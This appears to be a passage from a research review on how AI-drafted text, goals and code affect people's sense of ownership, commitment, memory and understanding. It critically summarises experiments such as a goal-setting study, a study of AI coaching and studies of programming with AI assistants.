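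Job satisfaction may matter as well. In *Beyond Performance*, a conference poster on 408 people, Lopez-Rodriguez, Alakbarli and colleagues (2026) found that using AI for a task lowered ownership and perceived meaning, but less so among people highly satisfied with their jobs.

### Ownership and felt responsibility

Losing ownership of a text would matter more for oversight if it also made people feel less responsible for the text. Rose, Coors and Weinmann (2026), in *Delegated Minds*, tested this with 138 people who did a writing task with or without a GPT-based assistant. In the theory by Pierce and colleagues, people come to feel that something is theirs by controlling it, putting themselves into it and knowing it well. Participants who used the assistant reported less of all three. They also felt that the text fitted their idea of themselves less well, and they felt less ownership of it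 and less responsibility for it.

Rose and colleagues found that ownership "fully mediates" the effect of AI use on responsibility, meaning that using the AI had no significant direct effect once ownership was accounted for. On this account, people feel less responsible because the text no longer feels like theirs, so a tool that preserved the feeling of ownership should preserve responsibility too.

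This finding calls for caution because, as in the goals experiment, the researchers did not randomly assign the feeling of ownership. Something else, such as conscientiousness, could have affected both ownership and responsibility. The two feelings are also hard to tell apart in a questionnaire. Joshi and Vogel, like Zhang and colleagues, include responsibility among the four ratings in their ownership score, so a close statistical link between the two may partly reflect overlapping questions.

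People can remain formally responsible for a text even when they feel less responsible for it. The people who signed AI postcards had accepted authorship in public, and a manager who approves a plan answers for it whether or not it feels like theirs. The practical risk is that an organisation relies on a signature from someone who feels little responsibility for what they signed. Rose and colleagues' experiment makes that plausible for writing tasks, but it did not test whether people who feel less responsible also check less.

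### When the AI imitates the writer

If people disown AI text partly because it doesn't sound like them, an AI that learned their style might help. Three teams have tested some form of this personalisation. Draxler and colleagues found no effect on ownership, Zhang and colleagues found an increase, and Qin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Personalization Paradox*, found a decrease.

| | Draxler and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues | Qin and colleagues |
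|---|---|---|---|
| What the AI learned from | The writer's answers to 18 questions and five older texts | A short sample of the writer's prose | Passages the writer highlighted in two articles |
| What the comparison group did | Gave the same texts and believed the AI used them | Gave no sample | Used an AI that drew on the whole articles |
| What the AI supplied | Whole postcards | One sentence at a time | Up to a paragraph at a time |
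| AI's share of the final text | All or most of it | About 30%, plus 5 points with personalisation | 71%, or 92% with personalisation |
| Effect of personalisation on ownership | None found | 0.43 points higher out of 7 | 1.08 points lower out of 7 |

In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the AI personalised its suggestions by summarising each person's writing sample in five traits, such as tone and sentence structure, and then trying to match them. This raised people's sense of ownership by 0.43 points, a bit less than half of what they had lost by using AI. The personalised suggestions tended to match how formally the person wrote, and people accepted more of them than of the unpersonalised ones, which often used stock phrases about innovative mindsets and the company's vision.

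Draxler and colleagues' null result raises a doubt about that gain. They gave half of their participants a model trained on the participants' own writing and the other half a standard model, but told everyone that the AI was personalised. They found no difference in ownership between the two groups. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, only the personalised group handed in a writing sample, so some of the gain might have come from handing it in, or from expecting the AI to sound like them. However, Draxler and colleagues had only 15 people in each group, and their statistical test favoured "no difference" by a factor of just 2.4, so they could easily have missed a gain of the size that Zhang and colleagues found.

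Qin and colleagues had 46 people read two newspaper articles with opposing views on a topic and then write an argumentative essay with an AI's help. In one group, the AI could use only the passages the reader had highlighted, while in the other it used both articles in full. Choosing the material was meant to give people more control, but the first group highlighted 45% of the text, compared with 5% in the other group. They also accepted more of what the AI wrote and made about a third as many edits. Qin and colleagues describe this highlighting as "feeding the AI", and found that people in this group who highlighted more felt less ownership.

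These people felt less ownership even though they had spent almost three more minutes reading than the comparison group. This is consistent with the evidence from the memory and furniture experiments that time and effort alone are not enough to create a sense of ownership. A reader can highlight nearly half of an article without deciding what they think.

The simplest explanation for the opposite results is that personalisation can make each AI sentence feel more like one's own, but can also reduce ownership by leading people to accept more AI sentences. Zhang and colleagues' software matched people's style and raised the AI's share of the text by only 5 percentage points, so the first effect could have outweighed the second. Qin and colleagues' software did not match people's style and raised the share by 21 points, which left only the second effect. This explanation is a guess after the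 fact, because the experiments also differed in length, task and how much text the AI offered at once.

The questionnaires also differed. One of Qin and colleagues' ownership items was "I am the main contributor to the content of the resulting text." Someone whose essay is 92% AI text should disagree with that even if they feel attached to the essay. Zhang and colleagues' questions were more about personal and emotional connection, which a familiar style might affect more easily. So an AI that writes a manager's plan in the manager's own style might well make the plan feel more familiar, even though the manager contributes no more to its steps.

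### Text that nobody has to act on

Across these experiments, people generally feel more ownership when they contribute more, and deciding what a text says seems to matter more than how many words they type. But nearly all of the evidence comes from questions people answered right after a short task, and their answers mix a feeling of ownership with a judgment about who did the work. Someone who pastes in an AI's text and says it isn't really theirs is being accurate, but might still defend it in a meeting or check it carefully before sending it.

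The participants also had little reason to care what happened to their texts afterwards. Nobody received the postcards, which described an imaginary trip, and the short stories had no use outside the experiment. A plan, by contrast, affects what its owner does next. The manager in the twelve-week example will spend three months carrying out steps that the AI chose. That could make people take more ownership of an AI's draft, since they have a reason to change whatever doesn't suit them, or it could make a plan that feels like someone else's easier to abandon. Chi and colleagues came closer to this situation by giving people two weeks to act on goals for their own lives, and found that people felt much less ownership of the goals that an AI had written.

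## Whether people commit to goals that an AI wrote for them

Chi and colleagues ran their goals experiment with 470 US adults in early 2026, when people make New Year's resolutions. They excluded anyone who had already made resolutions so that participants would form their goals during the study rather than recall old ones.

### The experiment

Everyone began by writing at least 100 words in response to a prompt about where they had spent their time, energy and attention over the past year, and what had felt rewarding or frustrating. The prompt did not mention goals.

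Chi and colleagues then split the participants at random. One group read a paragraph about SMART goals (specific, measurable, achievable, relevant and time-bound) and wrote three of their own, each 30 to 50 words long. The software blocked copying and pasting to keep out AI-written text. For the other group, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 turned each person's reflection into three SMART goals of the same length, written in the first person. These participants retyped the goals word for word, which kept the amount of typing similar in the two groups.

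The AI's goals met the SMART standard much better than the goals people wrote themselves. Another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored all 1,410 goals from 1 to 5, and the AI's goals averaged 4.69, against 3.70 for people's own. Because an AI judge might favour AI writing, four people also scored a sample of 90 goals. They gave lower scores overall but found a wider gap, 4.29 against 3.06. However, a judge who sees only the text of a goal can't tell whether the person wants it.

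The participants could tell, and they rated their goals very differently:

| Average rating, from 1 to 7 | Own goals, first day | AI's goals, first day | Own goals, two weeks later | AI's goals, two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | 6.22 | 4.19 | 5.84 | 4.23 |
| Commitment | 6.05 | 4.53 | 5.67 | 4.35 |
| Confidence of achieving the goal | 5.70 | 4.98 | 5.22 | 4.55 |
| Importance | 6.30 | 4.92 | not asked | not asked |
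| Difficulty | 4.66 | 4.09 | not asked | not asked |
| Clarity | 6.07 | 6.18 | not asked | not asked |

On the first day, the gaps in ownership (d = 1.38), commitment (d = 1.19) and importance (d = 1.13) were all larger than one standard deviation. People with AI-written goals thought their goals would be easier to achieve than the other group did, but were less confident of achieving them. They also found their goals no clearer, although the AI's goals contained more dates and numbers.

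Commitment varied about twice as much among people with AI-written goals as among those who wrote their own (a standard deviation of 1.63 against 0.78). So some people with AI-written goals must have been about as committed as those who wrote their own, while others hardly cared about their goals.

The loss of ownership was also about 55% larger for people with low general confidence in their abilities than for people with high confidence. This troubles Chi and colleagues because they expect unconfident people to be the most likely to ask an AI for help, though they base that on earlier theory and did not measure it. The difference between the two groups explained only 1.5% of the variation in ownership, so general confidence is a poor guide to how someone will feel about goals an AI wrote for them.

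### Two weeks later

After two weeks, 332 people came back, in nearly equal numbers from the two groups. They first wrote down what they remembered of each goal. Those who had written their own goals recalled the topics and details more accurately, consistent with the generation effect, even though the AI's goals contained more figures and deadlines to remember.

Chi and colleagues then showed everyone their goals and asked, for each one, whether they had taken at least one concrete action towards it. People who had written their own goals had acted on an average of 1.95 of the three, compared with 1.43 for people with AI-written goals. Of those who wrote their own, 72.8% had acted on two or more, compared with 46.6% of those with AI-written goals.

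That is a big difference in behaviour, but the gap in the number of goals acted on (about d = 0.55) is roughly half the gap in commitment. Even half-hearted people can manage one action in a fortnight. The typical person in the AI group still did something about one or two goals they had not chosen.

Average ownership in the AI group barely changed, from 4.19 at the start to 4.23 two weeks later. Among people who returned, commitment dropped by 0.41 points for those who had written their own goals and by 0.05 for those given AI-written goals. Chi and colleagues attribute the smaller drop to a floor effect, in which commitment was already too low to fall much further, but a score of about 4.5 on a scale from 1 to 7 leaves plenty of room to fall. It seems more likely that people who wrote their own goals started with an enthusiasm that was bound to fade a little. Two weeks may also be too short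 for people to come to see an AI's goals as their own.

### How much of the gap ownership explains

Chi and colleagues used mediation analysis to compare goal quality and feelings of ownership as explanations for the gap in motivation. Ownership accounted for between 84% and 108% of the difference in first-day ratings. A figure above 100% means that, among people who felt equal ownership, those with AI-written goals gave slightly more favourable ratings.

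Ownership explained an estimated 32% of the difference in action two weeks later, but this estimate is very imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the indirect effect runs from 0.02 to 0.81, so ownership might explain almost none of the difference or more than half of it.

The much higher percentages for the first-day ratings are less impressive than they look. One ownership item, about "a strong sense of personal connection" to the goals, was nearly the same as the importance item, about whether each goal "reflects what I truly want". People also rated their commitment before they answered the ownership questions, so in this analysis the supposed cause was measured after its effect.

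SMART quality explained none of the gap in commitment, importance or confidence. But nearly all of the AI's goals had almost the same high score (a standard deviation of 0.14), so the analysis had little variation to work with in that group. It is safer to conclude that good wording didn't make up for whatever the AI's goals lacked than that wording never matters.

### What else differed between the groups

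The experiment is good evidence that people act less on goals they receive in this way than on goals they write themselves. It is weaker evidence about why, because the two groups differed in more than who wrote the goals.

The most important difference between the two sets of goals is probably what they were about. Everyone did the same reflection task, which controlled the information the AI had but did not make the two sets of goals alike. People who wrote their own could draw on everything they knew about themselves, including things they had already begun. Someone who already went to the gym on Tuesdays could write a gym goal and truthfully report progress two weeks later. The AI had only a short account of the person's last year, and a person may describe a frustrating job at length without wanting a goal about it. If the AI's goals fitted people less well, that would lower both ownership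 and action. Commitment would also vary widely in the AI group, as it did, if the AI's goals fitted some people well and others badly.

The instructions to the AI may have added to this by requiring three goals from clearly different areas of life. People writing their own goals could choose any areas, and someone with three fitness goals can advance all of them with one run.

Participants also could not edit the AI's goals, reject one or ask for another, which almost any real user would do. Chi and colleagues argue that retyping the goals probably made the ownership gap smaller, and the T-shirt experiments, in which copying a design raised people's bids, somewhat support this. But people may also find it irritating to type out, in the first person, an ambition they don't have.

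Finally, the measure of action depended on honest answers. People find it more awkward to admit having done nothing about a goal they wrote two weeks earlier than about one a machine wrote. Chi and colleagues did ask people to describe each action, which makes inventing one harder.

A cleaner test would have all participants name three things they want to do, then have an AI write the full goals for half of the participants while the rest write their own. Both groups would choose their own aims, so only the author of the goals would differ. A third group with goals from a human coach would also be useful, because without it researchers couldn't tell whether people were reacting to the AI or to having someone else set their goals.

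### Goals that other people assign

Psychologists have long studied assigned goals, and they spent much of the 1980s arguing about how much it matters who sets a goal. Chi and colleagues write that classical goal-setting theory implicitly assumed that people set their own goals, and they present their result as a limit on the theory. That claim is hard to reconcile with their own summary of the field, where they note that the theory's founders, Edwin Locke and Gary Latham, distinguished goals that people set themselves, goals they help to set and goals that others assign.

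*It Was Science at Its Best*, a retrospective from the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology, describes how Latham and Miriam Erez settled their disagreement over whether people should help set their own goals. Latham held that taking part did little for commitment or performance. Erez held the opposite, and each had experiments supporting their view. They went through each other's studies and then designed new experiments together, with Locke as mediator.

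Latham, Erez and Locke published the results in 1988. Much of the disagreement arose from how the experimenters had presented the assigned goals. People who were given a reason for their goal did about as well as those who had helped set theirs, while people who were told their goal curtly and without explanation did worse.

By this standard, the AI in the 2026 experiment was curt. It was instructed to return only three goals, so participants never learned why it had picked them. An AI could easily have explained, for instance, that it was proposing a goal about leaving work on time because someone had described evenings with their daughter as the best part of the year. None of the experiments on AI and goals described here tested whether such reasons would restore commitment.

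The results of the 1988 experiments may not apply to goals written by an AI. Participants worked on laboratory tasks that belonged to the experimenter, who was entitled to decide what counted as a good result. An AI has no similar right to decide what someone should do with their year. People also know much more about their own lives than the AI does, so they may learn nothing new from the reasons it gives for a goal.

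Explanations are more promising for work plans, because an AI may know things that the person doesn't. If the AI had told the manager that the transfer must finish by week eight because the old contract ends then, the manager would have had a reason to care about the date. But bad reasons can persuade people too, and a fluent explanation might have made the manager more committed to a plan with no test period.

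Psychologists often cite a 1999 meta-analysis of goal commitment research by Howard Klein and colleagues for the point that commitment matters most when a goal is difficult. People will finish an easy task whether or not they care about it, but a difficult one, such as a software transfer that runs into trouble in week seven, needs somebody who wants it to succeed.

The old research also implies that, for most people in an organisation, an AI-drafted plan should be compared with a plan somebody else wrote, since that is what they usually carry out. The manager's team would have been assigned the plan even if the manager had worked on it for a week. Team members therefore have less to lose from AI drafting than the manager does, provided that someone can still explain the plan to them.

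### Having an AI choose among one's own goals

In *A Cautionary Tale About AI-Generated Goal Suggestions* (Lieder, Chen and colleagues, 2022), the AI recommended goals but did not write them. Users entered at least five goals of their own, with milestones, and estimated how valuable each goal was and how long it would take. A planning algorithm, rather than a language model, then recommended which goal to put first.

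The experiment had 259 participants in three groups. One group received a goal that the algorithm chose, a second received a goal that the software picked at random from their list, and a third named their most important goal without using the software. The median motivation rating, out of 10, was 8 for people who named their own goal, 6.3 for those given the algorithm's choice, and 6 for those given a random one. The difference between the last two was not significant. People planned to spend a median of eight hours in the following week on a goal they had picked themselves, and two hours on one that the algorithm had picked.

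People in all three groups had thought of the goals themselves, so the lower motivation can't have come from an AI's wording. It may have come from losing the choice. But part of it arose because the third group rated the goal that mattered most to them, while the other groups rated one that might have been fourth on their list.

The algorithm also chose goals badly. It ranked them by value per hour of work, which in practice favoured small tasks that people could finish quickly. Participants rated its suggestions as less useful and less interesting than the random ones, but were about equally satisfied with both, so their satisfaction didn't show that the algorithm was doing worse than chance.

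Lieder and colleagues proposed asking users whether they wanted the top suggestion or one of the others. A tool that drafts goals could similarly offer ten and let the person keep three. That would restore some control and let people discard goals that don't fit, which would address two of the most likely causes of the loss that Chi and colleagues found.

### The effect of the AI label

People in the goals experiment knew that an AI had written their goals, and that knowledge alone could have put them off. *When AI Does the Work* (Nikolova, Milanova and Wang, 2026) tested the effect of an AI label in nationally representative surveys of 1,511 people in the United States and 2,117 in the Netherlands.

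Nikolova and colleagues asked participants to help choose a slogan for a campaign to get people to drink more water. All participants rated the same three slogans, but half read that a marketing professional had written them and half that AI marketing software had. The researchers measured voluntary effort by whether participants took up an optional invitation to offer their own slogan at the end, and about 26% did. The AI label lowered that share by 3.4 percentage points, or about 13%. It also made the task feel slightly less meaningful, by 0.07 standard deviations, and led people to rate the slogans as less creative and less persuasive.

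Brookings' *When people think AI did the creative work*, a summary by the same researchers, describes the effects as similar in both countries. That is a generous description of the results for effort, which dropped by about 4.5 points in the Netherlands and well under one point in the United States, where the drop was not statistically significant. The difference between the countries could be due to chance, so the data are consistent with a modest effect in both or an effect in only one.

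Earlier work by Abel and Johnson, which Nikolova and colleagues discuss, found the opposite. People read a short story labeled as written by an AI or by a human, and could then do some typing work to earn the ending. Those who believed an AI had written the story typed about 19% more words. But that figure covers only people who chose to type, and typing to earn an ending is a different kind of effort from offering one's own idea.

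The slogan result is a reason to expect a team to volunteer fewer ideas about a plan if they know an AI drafted it. But the AI label probably explains little of the gap in the goals experiment. The label shifted people's feelings about the task by less than a tenth of a standard deviation, while AI-written goals lowered commitment by more than one standard deviation. The label may matter more for a goal for one's own life, which is much more personal than a slogan about drinking water, but its effect would have to be many times larger to explain much of the gap.

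### When people write the goals and a chatbot comments

Chi and colleagues recommend that people write the first draft of a goal and let an AI suggest revisions. Schimpf, Maier and colleagues had already tested roughly this kind of tool in *Supporting Effective Goal Setting with LLM-Based Chatbots* (2026), with somewhat disappointing results.

In December 2024, researchers gave each of 543 people in the UK one of five chatbots. Each person wrote a goal that mattered to them and an if-then plan that tied an action to a cue, such as going for a run after getting home on Monday. The simplest chatbot worked like a form. It explained what makes a good goal and a good plan, then recorded the answers. The second guided people step by step with fixed messages and no AI. The other three added AI to these steps. One offered examples suited to the person's goal, one pointed out what was missing and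 asked for it, and one did both.

| Chatbot | How specific the goal was (0–4) | Quality of the if-then plan (0–4) | Commitment (1–5) | Intention to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple form | 2.15 | 0.85 | 4.22 | 5.87 |
| Scripted steps | 2.74 | 2.11 | 4.06 | 5.56 |
| Steps and AI examples | 2.63 | 1.79 | 3.93 | 5.52 |
| Steps and AI feedback | 3.41 | 3.29 | 3.96 | 5.36 |
| Steps, AI examples and AI feedback | 3.62 | 3.24 | 3.96 | 5.22 |

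Feedback improved goals and plans the most. Adding the AI's examples to the scripted steps brought no further improvement, perhaps because reading three sample goals doesn't show people what is wrong with their own. Although the goals got better, people's intention to act on them was significantly lower with the most complete version of the chatbot than with the simple form.

The article gives conflicting figures for the difference in commitment between the fullest chatbot and the form. The main text puts the total difference at only −0.10 points, which could be due to chance. The group averages differ by 0.26 points, or about 0.4 standard deviations, and chance would rarely produce a gap that large in groups of this size. The loss of commitment was probably real, though only about a third as large as the loss in the goals experiment.

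Schimpf and colleagues offer two main explanations for the drop in intention. One is that being questioned by a chatbot makes people feel less in charge. The other is that specifying a goal shows people how much work it will take. "Get fit" sounds pleasant, while running at six every Monday and Thursday until June may not. The averages in the table fit the second explanation slightly better, since almost half of the drop appears with the scripted steps, which involved no AI. If that is right, some of the lost commitment was unfounded optimism. A person who drops a goal after seeing how much work it will take has learned something useful, and a manager who became less keen on a twelve-week plan after working out its details might have been right to.

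People in this experiment wrote their own goals, but those who got the most help ended up less determined than those who filled in a form. This complicates the idea that writing their own goals protects people's motivation. Commitment is therefore a doubtful measure of whether a planning tool works unless someone also checks what people do afterward, which the chatbot comparison did not do.

### Feeling answerable to a chatbot

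A later trial, led by the same researcher, did follow people up. For *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability* (2026), Schimpf, Voigt and Bohné assigned 517 employed adults to one of three ways of setting three career goals for the coming month. One group talked to "Leon", an AI career coach running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, for about 22 minutes and 49 messages on average. A second group answered written questions on much the same topics, with no conversation. The third group only typed in their goals.

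Two weeks later, the 323 people in the final analysis rated their progress from 1 to 7. The coached group averaged 3.45, the questionnaire group 3.34 and the group without support 3.02. Coaching did significantly better than no support (d = 0.33), but the difference between coaching and the questionnaire was so small (d = 0.08) that it could easily be due to chance.

The questionnaire took at least 20 minutes, and of the 84 people in the trial who gave up before finishing, 53 were in the questionnaire group. Those who stayed may have been unusually determined, which would make the questionnaire look more effective than it was and hide some of the coach's advantage.

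The conversation clearly made people feel more accountable. Coached participants agreed more strongly than those who answered the questionnaire that the goal-setting system would hold them to their goals (d = 0.43). People who felt more accountable also reported more progress, and in the mediation analysis, accountability explained all of the coach's small and uncertain lead over the questionnaire.

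People in the same study reported their own progress. Someone who feels answerable to a coaching app may work harder, or may just report more progress than they made. Checking what people actually did, such as whether they sent a job application they had planned to send, would distinguish between the two.

The three groups did not differ in commitment at either point, even though they differed in progress. Evidently, people can get more done because they expect someone to ask about it, without being more determined to reach the goal.

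Different comparison groups help explain why an AI helped in this trial but did harm in the goals experiment, though both followed people for two weeks. People who wrote their own goals in the experiment by Chi and colleagues had first written a reflection, so they were more like this trial's questionnaire group than its group without support. The AI coach made little or no difference to progress compared with the questionnaire. So reflection followed by a conversation with an AI worked about as well as reflection alone, while reflection followed by a finished set of AI goals worked much worse.

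The AIs also had different roles. Leon had instructions to follow the goals users thought most important, even if they were unrelated to work, and 40% of the goals in the coached group were not about careers, compared with 11% in the questionnaire group. The AI in the goals experiment had no way to detect a wrong guess. This is more evidence that people lose motivation when they have no say in what they pursue, but can accept a good deal of help with the wording.

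This gives some reassurance that people will carry out AI-drafted plans at work. A manager has a boss, a team and a deadline, which probably create more accountability than a chatbot named Leon can, so the manager may well follow a plan that feels like someone else's. But people who answer only for progress have a reason to keep to the plan and little reason to ask whether it is sound. The manager's team could have reported good progress for six weeks on a plan that left no time for a test.

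## What people remember and understand of work an AI drafted

When the team finds in week seven that the plan leaves no time for a test, the manager has to change it quickly. To do that, the manager must know what is in the plan, including which steps depend on which. The manager must also know the reasons behind it, because someone who doesn't know why the transfer comes before the training can't tell whether it is safe to swap them. Knowing who thought of each step also helps, because a date that the manager agreed with the supplier deserves more trust than one the AI filled in.

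A plan rarely records the reasons for each step or who proposed it, so people mostly have to remember both. People in the goals experiment recalled AI-written goals less well than their own. More detailed evidence on memory and understanding comes from studies of people who wrote essays or computer programs with an AI.

### Remembering what the draft says

In the best-known study, *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025), 54 people wrote essays while electrodes recorded their brain activity. A third could use ChatGPT, a third could use a search engine, and a third had no tools. A few minutes after writing, five out of six ChatGPT users could not quote from their own essays. People who wrote without tools did much better.

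The study only weakly supports any broad claim about AI and thinking. Each group had only 18 people, and only 18 people in total took part in the last session, when some ChatGPT users wrote without it. The ChatGPT users showed the least connectivity between brain regions, but Kosmyna told Scientific American that more connectivity isn't necessarily good or bad (*Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?*). In *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) argue for interpreting the results more conservatively. Quoting is also a narrow test, because someone can forget an essay's wording and still know its argument.

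Even so, a similar experiment has since found the same kind of loss. Bergh, Vassar and colleagues (2026), in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, gave 55 computer science students half an hour to complete three short programs, using either ChatGPT or a web search with the AI features turned off. The ChatGPT users wrote better programs, scoring 89% against 69%. Everyone then answered ten questions about the tasks and their own solutions without seeing their code. The ChatGPT users scored 41% and the others 53%. Two days later, the scores were 39% and 52%.

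On one question, students had to recall any line of code they had submitted. Seven of the 29 ChatGPT users couldn't, compared with one of the 26 others. Two days later, 12 ChatGPT users and one other student couldn't. This loss is clear but far smaller than in the essay study. Part of it may be because the ChatGPT users spent less time on the programs, about 16 minutes compared with 24. The overall gap between the groups didn't widen significantly over the two days, although the generation effect usually grows with delay. Answering the same questions twice may have kept both groups' memories fresh.

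Forgetting a plan's wording is more a nuisance than a danger if the manager still has the plan open on screen. It would be more serious if the manager had never understood it.

### Understanding why

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested what programmers understood after coding with AI help. They recruited 52 people who wrote Python code at least weekly but had never used Trio, a library for running several operations at overlapping times. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two tasks that required Trio. Half also had a chat assistant that could write the complete, correct solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI, in which they had to find errors, read code and explain concepts.

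The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27 (d = 0.74), a gap of about 15 percentage points. InfoQ (2026) reports a slightly wider gap, with averages of 50% with AI and 67% without. The AI group was not significantly faster, but everyone in it finished both tasks, while four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time.

The largest gap was on questions about finding errors. Shen and Tamkin suggest that people learned this skill by making mistakes and fixing them. The typical person without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one for the typical AI user. Planning may work the same way. A manager who schedules twelve weeks of work without AI might discover that two jobs need the same engineer in week four. An AI's draft may already resolve such conflicts, so the manager gets a better schedule but doesn't learn where it has little slack.

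People in the AI group used the assistant very differently, and Shen and Tamkin sorted them by watching recordings of their screens:

| How people used the AI | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
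| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Started with questions, then left the coding to it | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Kept asking it to fix or check the code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

The top row is encouraging for AI-drafted plans because the people in it let the AI write the first version and still understood it well, but there were only two of them. As *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out, people also chose their own way of working, so those who asked good questions may have been more curious or able programmers to begin with.

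People who typed out the AI's code by hand scored about as well as those who pasted it. In the T-shirt experiments, though, copying a design was enough to make people value it more. Apparently people can become attached to something by copying it, without learning much about it.

Not every trial has found that AI harms understanding. In a trial with 211 participants, Contractor and Reyes (*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, 2026) found that access to an AI while studying raised scores on a later test without AI by about 0.27 standard deviations. A smaller gain remained after a week. Excluding students who broke the rules on the first test gives estimates between 0.15 and 0.27, depending on how the researchers identified those students.

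The difference between the two results may partly reflect what people asked the AI for. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* reports that the gains in the Contractor and Reyes trial were concentrated among people who had the AI explain concepts, while people who had it generate text lost their gains when they no longer had the AI. It also describes a set of trials with 1,222 participants in which AI help lowered later performance without AI by about 0.42 standard deviations, mainly among people who asked for solutions instead of hints. These comparisons, too, depend on how people chose to use the AI, but they agree across several trials. They suggest that a manager who asks why the transfer comes first will understand more than one who asks only for a finished schedule.

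*(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) tested people's knowledge of their own work rather than of a library. In the study, 54 computer science students built a web page for a game similar to tic-tac-toe. Half used an agent that edited their files directly. The other half used a chatbot that supplied no more than five lines of generic code at a time, so they had to write or adapt most of the program themselves. The students then answered questions about their own code, most of which they could no longer see.

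The agent's users had built better games but understood their code much less well (d above 0.8). They were worse at recognising what their code contained and at saying what a given part was for, but did about as well as the others on questions about what would happen if a part changed. Balepur and colleagues think those questions may have been too easy, or that people who work with an agent learn how the page behaves but not how the code produces that behaviour. A manager might similarly know that a late transfer delays the launch without knowing why the plan has two separate transfers.

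The students who used the agent recognised that they understood less but still preferred it. Other people can't tell from a good result that this understanding is missing. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), a study of 10,419 users of a programming contest site, points out that two programmers can produce the same AI-assisted work and differ in the skill they have acquired. Similarly, a director can't tell from a sound twelve-week plan whether the manager could defend it.

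### Changing the work when circumstances change

Understanding matters most when somebody has to alter the work, and a few programming experiments come close to testing this. After the questions, Balepur and colleagues gave all their students 20 minutes to add a new way to win, coloured symbols and a reset button to their games. Everyone now had only the limited chatbot, and the students who had used the agent earlier did slightly better, if anything.

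The agent's users had started from better code, though. When Balepur and colleagues compared students whose first versions were equally good, those who had used the agent did worse at extending them. The researchers conclude that the agent gave people a better starting point but left them less able to build on it. That is plausible, but this comparison may exaggerate the harm, because a student who matched the agent's quality while writing most of the code by hand was probably an unusually good programmer. A 12-question background quiz can only partly correct for that.

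*Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners* (2023), an experiment with beginners, also found no harm. Those who had used an AI to write programs later modified working programs by hand about as well as those who hadn't, scoring 66% against 58%, a difference that could be due to chance. Both groups modified the standard solutions to earlier tasks, so nobody had to work from their own flawed draft.

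*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) came closest to testing repair. Its 35 participants each wrote one short program alone and one with a chatbot, and read the description of a third without writing it. The researchers made sure all three programs worked, then secretly changed them in four or five places, for example by turning a plus into a minus. They then asked the participants to find the changes.

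People found 88.5% of the faults in the program they had written themselves, 80% in the one they had written with AI and 66.9% in the one they had never seen. The searches took about two minutes, two and a half minutes and four minutes, respectively. So people who worked with the AI still knew a good deal about the program, though less than if they had written it alone. Using the AI saved them ten minutes of programming and added only about half a minute to a search, but they also missed more faults. Ten participants admitted that they had checked the AI's code only superficially, and one called it "a problem for my future self."

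These results are weaker evidence about flaws in the original draft. Participants credited their memory of the original code for finding 59% of the faults they caught in their own programs, compared with 34% in the AI-assisted programs. Remembering a program that used to work helps a great deal in spotting what someone has changed, but it doesn't help in finding a mistake that was there from the start, like the manager's missing test period.

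None of these experiments tested whether people can explain, adapt or repair an AI-drafted plan. Programs are an easier test than plans, because a programmer can run a program and see at once if it fails, while a plan's flaws may not show for weeks. The reasons behind a plan also depend on facts about people and suppliers that aren't in the text.

A suitable experiment would have managers write a project plan, edit an AI's draft or approve one unchanged. Two weeks later, the researchers would announce that the supplier was running a month late. Each manager would explain the original order of steps and produce a revised plan, and experts would score both without knowing who had written what. A further group should take over a colleague's plan, since that is often the real alternative. Some participants should be allowed to consult the AI again, as most managers would. A capable AI might well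 repair the schedule faster than any of them, in which case the experiment should measure whether managers can tell a good repair from a bad one.

### Remembering who thought of it

People can also be wrong about where an idea came from, which psychologists call source confusion. *The AI Memory Gap* (Zindulka, Goller and colleagues, 2026) tested how often this happens after people work with a chatbot.

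Each of 184 participants came up with five ideas, one to three words long, for each of eight problems, such as how to reduce plastic waste in the oceans. They worked alone on half of the problems and used a chatbot for the other half, where they had to paste in its words. They then wrote a sentence elaborating on each of the 40 ideas, again using the chatbot for half of them. Some sentences therefore developed a person's own idea in the AI's words, and others developed the AI's idea in the person's words.

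About a week later, participants saw their 40 sentences, without the original keywords, mixed with 20 they had never seen. For each sentence they remembered working on, they said whether they had come up with the idea alone or with AI, whether they had written the sentence alone or with AI, and how sure they were. Fewer than one in ten had guessed beforehand that the study was about memory. The percentages below are estimates from a statistical model that allows for differences between participants.

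| Who supplied the idea | Who wrote the sentence | Correct about the idea | Correct about the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person | The person | 92% | 92% |
| The AI | The person | 38% | 79% |
| The person | The AI | 64% | 80% |
| The AI | The AI | 79% | 89% |

In the second row, people identified the source of these ideas only 38% of the time, though guessing between two answers would be right about half the time. They took roughly six in ten of the AI's ideas for their own when they had worded those ideas themselves. They also credited the AI with about a third of their own ideas when it had written the sentence.

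People probably judged whose idea it was by how the sentence was worded. More than half said they used clues such as tone and grammar to decide. Someone who recognised their own phrasing could easily conclude that the idea was theirs too.

When an idea came from the AI but the wording was the person's own, confidence averaged 80 out of 100, and people were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

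Zindulka and colleagues used a second statistical model to separate memory from lucky guesses. In this model, people either recognise a sentence or don't, then either remember its source or don't, and guess when they don't. The researchers estimated that people recognised 86% of the items they had worked on. Among those, people remembered the source of the idea 39% of the time and the source of the sentence 62% of the time. When guessing about ideas, they chose "AI" 43% of the time, so they leaned slightly towards claiming the ideas as their own, but they leaned towards crediting the AI when guessing about sentences.

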